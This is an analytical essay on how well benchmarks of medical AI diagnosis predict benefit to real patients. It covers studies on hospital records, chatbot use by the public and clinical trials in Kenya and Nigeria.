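It takes several steps to get from a benchmark score to the claim that a model would help patients in a clinic. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed a way to check such claims by writing out each step of the argument and looking for evidence for it. The argument usually has four steps. Scoring turns an answer into a mark. Generalization treats the marks on these questions as a guide to marks on similar questions, and extrapolation treats them as a guide to performance in real life. The last step is a decision, such as licensing a doctor or buying a program.

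On CPC-Bench, o3 had a top-10 accuracy of 84%. Using that result to justify installing o3 in a clinic requires four assumptions: the grader was right to accept 84% of its lists of diagnoses (scoring), o3 would do about as well on next year's conferences (generalization), it would also do well with ordinary patients (extrapolation), and those patients would be better off if it were installed (decision). Testing o3 on 10,000 more conferences would make the generalization nearly certain, but it wouldn't show how well o3 would do with ordinary patients.

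Most research on these benchmarks concerns scoring and generalization. Evidence for extrapolation comes mainly from benchmarks built from hospital records, and evidence for the decision comes from studies in which people use the models. The decision needs its own evidence because even accurate advice doesn't help if doctors ignore it or already know it.

### Patients who don't have the disease

Every patient in a diagnostic conference is ill, usually with a rare disease or an unusual form of a common one, but many people who visit a doctor have a cold, a strained muscle or no detectable illness. A benchmark without such patients can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm.

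The number of false alarms depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

chance that a positive finding is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a finding has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and doctors look for it in 1,000 patients:

| | Half of the patients have the disease | One in 100 has it |
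|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with the finding | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy patients with the finding | 50 | 99 |
| Chance that the finding is right | 90% | 8% |

Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore behave very differently in a clinic. Suppose each suggests a certain cancer for 90% of the patients who have it, but one also suggests it for 1% of the patients who don't, and the other for 20%. They get the same score on a set of confirmed cases. Among 1,000 clinic patients, ten of whom have the cancer, the first model raises about ten false alarms and the second about 200. Each false alarm may lead to a scan, a biopsy and weeks of fear for the patient.

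Sensitivity may also change, and it's hard to say in which direction. A disease may be easier to recognize in someone ill enough to become a conference case than in someone first visiting a family doctor. But editors choose puzzling cases, so a model might do better with ordinary appendicitis than its score on conference cases suggests.

In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around common conditions to correct the emphasis on difficult cases. They split each of 1,238 questions from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, into steps that follow the order of a medical record, from history to examination to test results. At each step, the test-taker lists the conditions it suspects. When little is known, the reference answer may be as broad as "respiratory disorder", and a test-taker who names a specific lung disease gets no credit.

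On the 305 test problems, o3-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.72, compared with 0.65 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for GPT-5.2. F1 penalizes both missed and extra diagnoses. DeepSeek-R1 may have had an unfair advantage, because it drafted the reference answers for 558 of the questions and the reviewers left more than half of those drafts unchanged. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear whether 0.72 is a good score.

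The models normally saw the correct answers to the earlier steps of each case. When o3-mini had to continue from its own earlier answers, its score fell to 0.10, and it never recovered after a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues conclude that errors carried forward are a fundamental obstacle to clinical use. Those errors can't explain the whole drop, because the score was already 0.52 lower at the first step, when there should have been no earlier diagnosis to carry forward. Something else about the set-up probably changed too.

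The diseases in ASCENT are more ordinary, but exam writers made up the patients. Nearly all of these patients have a condition to diagnose, and the question includes the details needed to diagnose it.

### Cases taken from hospital records

Teaching cases also contain better information than a doctor usually has. Narang (2026) points out in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that clinicians have cleaned up the cases, which can make models look better than they would with messy data. Adam Rodman, a researcher on Brodeur and colleagues' study, told Narang that models are poor at parts of the work that no vignette includes. A doctor in the room can examine the patient, phone other people and "hear the hesitation in their voices".

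Benchmarks made from hospital records use cases that nobody has edited for teaching, though they are still mostly text. An early one, MIMIC-CDM (2024), used PhysioNet's records of 2,400 patients with abdominal conditions. The study concluded that the models of the time were not reliable enough to manage complex cases on their own. Those models are long out of date, and the benchmark now has a public leaderboard for newer ones.

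Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) adapted the MIMIC-CDM method for a larger test in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. Their program, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, and prescribes drugs or schedules surgery. The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, an archive of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and cover eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a clot in the lung. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. On 311 of the cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a second group made up mostly of junior doctors scored 71.1%.

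The cases are easier than they sound because Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose main diagnosis at discharge matched the one from the emergency department. This rule was reasonable, since MIRA had access only to laboratory results from the first 24 hours and some diseases become apparent later. But it excluded the patients whom the emergency doctors had misdiagnosed, who most need a second opinion.

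The ordering system may also have held the physicians back. Doctors normally order a standard panel of blood tests with one click, but here everyone had to pick tests individually from a list of 246. The board-certified physicians requested 28% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, and MIRA requested 51%. A program can pick another ten tests without effort, while a doctor with dozens of cases to get through may well stop early. Nobody has measured how much of MIRA's ten-point lead comes from this.

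A side experiment gives a rare measurement of false alarms. The team built 80 cases of pneumonia or lung clots, and in about half of them the patient could safely go home. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, but also three of the 22 pneumonia patients and six of the 20 clot patients who didn't need one. For clots, 20 of its 26 admissions (77%) were therefore right. In a hospital where only one in five clot patients needed a bed, 45% of its clot admissions would be right at the same error rates.

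*ER-Reason* covers a much wider range of patients. Its 2026 version contains 25,174 notes from 3,984 visits to the emergency department of a large academic hospital, and the visits cover 395 different medical complaints. Models have to predict how urgent the case is, where the patient goes next and the final diagnosis. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, predicted the exact diagnostic code for 39.9% of the visits.

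Models score similarly low on BRIDGE, a benchmark of text from hospital records, case reports and online or in-person consultations in nine languages. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 95 models on it. The best scored 44.8%, while top scores on medical exams reach 92%.

SDBench's hospital cases also come from MIMIC-IV. Nori and colleagues describe them as closer in form to discharge summaries than the NEJM cases are. MAI-DxO's result on emergency admissions, reported in *Science*, appears to be based on these cases.

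| Benchmark | Patients or text | What counts as correct | Best AI score | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferber and colleagues | Admissions with one of eight diagnoses | Main diagnosis at discharge | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| SDBench, hospital cases | Patients admitted through emergency departments | Score of 4 or 5 from a model grader | 80% | 47% |
| *ER-Reason* | Emergency visits of all kinds | Exact diagnostic code | 39.9% | Not tested |
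| BRIDGE | Notes, case reports and consultations | Varies by task | 44.8% | Not reported |

### Why the scores are so far apart

In the table, two groups of doctors who worked on records from the same archive scored 78% and 47%. Differences in the doctors' ability alone are unlikely to explain the 31-point gap. Ferber's doctors repeatedly saw the same eight common or well-known diseases, while SDBench's cases were presumably more varied. An absolute score on hospital records may therefore depend more on how the benchmark's builders chose the patients than on who took the test.

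Requiring exact diagnosis codes explains little of the low scores on ER-Reason. GPT-5.2 Thinking still scored just 45.1% when its diagnosis only had to fall into the right one of 530 broad categories. A more likely reason is that many emergency visits end without a firm diagnosis. If the doctor recorded "abdominal pain" and the model answered "gastritis", the model's answer was counted wrong, even if the patient did have gastritis. Without physicians' scores on the same task, the 40% isn't evidence that models diagnose worse than doctors.

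BRIDGE's 44.8% is similarly hard to interpret. Its tasks include extracting facts from notes and assigning billing codes, which exams hardly test, so the drop from 92% doesn't isolate the effect of messy text. Researchers could measure that effect by giving a model the same questions twice, once with the original notes and once with a doctor's tidy summary.

The AI systems beat the doctors on written records where both took the test. They also beat the doctors at triage in the Boston emergency department experiment. These results make it unlikely that the models lead on the NEJM cases only because the vignettes are polished.

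Across the studies, models also tended to keep patients in hospital. In ER-Reason, GPT-5.2 got both the destination and the diagnosis right for 87% of the sicker patients but only 37% of those well enough to go home. The size of these figures is doubtful because together they imply far more correct diagnoses than the 43% that GPT-5.2 achieved by category on the whole set, so the joint measure must use a looser definition of a correct diagnosis. But all eight models did worse on the healthier patients, as one would expect if they overestimate how ill patients are, and MIRA's unnecessary admissions fit the same pattern.

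The results conflict on whether training in step-by-step reasoning helps. Reasoning models led on ASCENT, but in ER-Reason they did no better than ordinary models at updating their assessments as evidence arrived. ER-Reason tested this on 194 cases, using script concordance questions about several competing diagnoses. GPT-5.2 Thinking ended up ranking the correct diagnosis first in 70% of the cases. This rose to 88% when the researchers supplied the physicians' written explanations at every step, but *ER-Reason* acknowledges that those explanations may simply have pointed to the answer. Two physicians working independently chose the same point on the scale only 53% of the time, so small differences between models mean little here.

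All the diagnostic answer keys are based largely on what the treating doctors decided. Ferber and colleagues had a physician check 90 of their cases, and the physician confirmed all 90 diagnoses. But the physician was checking diagnoses already on record, which invites hindsight bias, and 90 out of 90 is still compatible with an error rate of 4%.

MIRA's results by disease suggest that its measured accuracy depends partly on how reliable the answer key is. It was scored correct in 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 72.4% of pneumonia cases. A surgeon can see an inflamed appendix, while a diagnosis of pneumonia may rest on a cough, a fever and a hazy patch on an X-ray. Pneumonia is also harder to distinguish from other illnesses, and the physicians did worse on it too. Still, the hospital's diagnosis may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as MIRA's errors, and we can't tell which from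 the discharge codes.

### When patients ask the questions

In a benchmark, the model receives what a doctor thought worth writing down, whereas a person at home has to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

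When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

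In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations. In the rest, the model never received, or misunderstood, the information it needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important details in 16 of them. Participants also left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants put in their answers, 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

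Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on licensing-exam questions covering the same topics as their scenarios, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. When they replaced the human participants with simulated ones played by a language model, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to those of the people.

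This finding also affects how to interpret Ferber and colleagues' results. MIRA's simulated patient gave consistent answers to rephrased questions 99.4% of the time. Its story came from a discharge summary that a doctor had written after the diagnosis was known. Ferber and colleagues argue that this affected MIRA and the physicians equally. That is true of the simulation, but with a real patient the physicians could also have used what they saw and heard.

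Trained actors are closer to real patients than teaching cases are. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes a study in which actors playing patients in 159 scenarios chatted by text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors. But the doctors weren't used to text chat, and an actor who has studied a role may describe the symptoms more clearly than a patient who is frightened or in pain.

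Bean's participants were not ill either. A person with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to keep asking questions, so the study may exaggerate the problem. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Even so, the gap between 95% and 34% is too large to attribute to role play without evidence.

The evidence on newer consumer products is contested. *ER-Reason* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including cases of impending respiratory failure. Critics replied that the study's exam-style format doesn't reflect how people talk to a chatbot. They may be right, but Bean's results suggest that a more realistic format could lower the scores.

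### In the clinic

The largest body of evidence from clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult program, built on an OpenAI model, checks clinicians' notes as they type and warns them when something looks wrong. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Physicians identified the errors by reviewing the records.

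A randomized trial at 16 of the clinics then measured patient outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first in the world to do this for generative AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to AI Consult and left 51 without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the researchers checked whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

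Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the result's direction because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401. Comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer, but the evidence of a benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then isn't statistically significant.

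The trial's result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, and more to account for patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

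Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Prescriptions of antibiotics for fever and of malaria drugs showed no clear improvement, though these groups were small.

One reason for the limited effect may be that clinicians often didn't take the advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% in part and 23% not at all. The experts thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified in 72% of the cases.

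*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, shows that better notes don't necessarily mean better care. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, saw each of 660 patients and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Neither version affected the patient's care, because a doctor then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. The doctor later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

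The health workers liked the advice and used it to change the diagnosis in 41% of the notes and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

Laboratory tests support the doctors at the clinic. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The model's advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia. The advice didn't significantly increase the number of cases they would have caught. A benchmark of confirmed cases can't measure false alarms like these added tests.

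The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and they were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's tests and prescriptions as towards them. The health workers followed about a third. Human review is meant to filter out bad suggestions, but the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

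This result has limits. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so many of the cases were beyond their usual work. A doctor's plan is also an imperfect standard, and the researchers couldn't measure whether patients would have recovered sooner. But the disagreement between the two sets of reviewers matters beyond Nigeria, because someone who reads a note can judge whether the plan fits the note but can't tell what the health worker failed to ask or notice. This was also true of the reviewers of the Penda notes, and it is true of the graders of every benchmark that scores written plans.

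Missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

### Trials now, or better benchmarks first?

The case for trials rests on the shortcomings of earlier methods. Exam scores didn't predict how people would fare with a chatbot, and simulated patients predicted it only weakly. In Nigeria, expert readers saw an improvement that the doctors on site did not. Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test health chatbots with real users before releasing them. Waiting doesn't keep patients away from chatbots, since surveys they cite suggest that one in six American adults already asks one about health at least once a month.

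Brodeur and colleagues also call for trials. Narang says their results suggest that medical AI is ready for the kind of controlled study that any new treatment gets. Rodman thinks the most obvious use of the technology is to watch for signs that a doctor is going in the wrong direction, which is a narrower task than diagnosis and perhaps easier to test.

Speed is the main argument for better benchmarks. *ER-Reason* calls prospective studies essential but too slow, and notes that o1-preview was obsolete before *Science* published the study of it. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o and was published about a year after the last patient enrolled. Trials are also a poor way to find rare harms. If bad advice kills one patient in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 patients will probably include no deaths from it, but a benchmark can deliberately include hundreds of dangerous situations.

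Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, want benchmarks to assess the reasoning, the safety of each step and the use of resources, as well as the final answer. One recent attempt is PhysicianBench, included in a survey of new benchmarks in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. A model has to work through a patient's record, taking an average of 27 actions per task, and the benchmark checks its work at 670 points across all tasks.

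Such benchmarks would catch more mistakes than a check of the final diagnosis, and they are a sensible way to choose which models to test in a trial. But the speed argument doesn't make them a substitute for trials. A trial of an outdated model still provides evidence about whether clinicians take good advice and reject bad advice, which a newer model won't necessarily change. A more detailed benchmark also doesn't establish by itself that its scores predict results in a clinic. Testing that requires running several models with different scores in the same clinics and seeing whether the higher-scoring ones help more.

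The Nigerian design could make this quicker. It produced a plan with and without the model for every patient, so it needed far fewer patients than a trial that compares separate groups, and it exposed nobody to the model's mistakes. All the visits took place in less than four months. Researchers could also give the saved notes to each new model and compare its advice with the laboratory results. This would not show whether health workers would follow the advice, but it could measure false alarms as well as missed diseases, because the patients came from a clinic's waiting room and many of their tests were negative.
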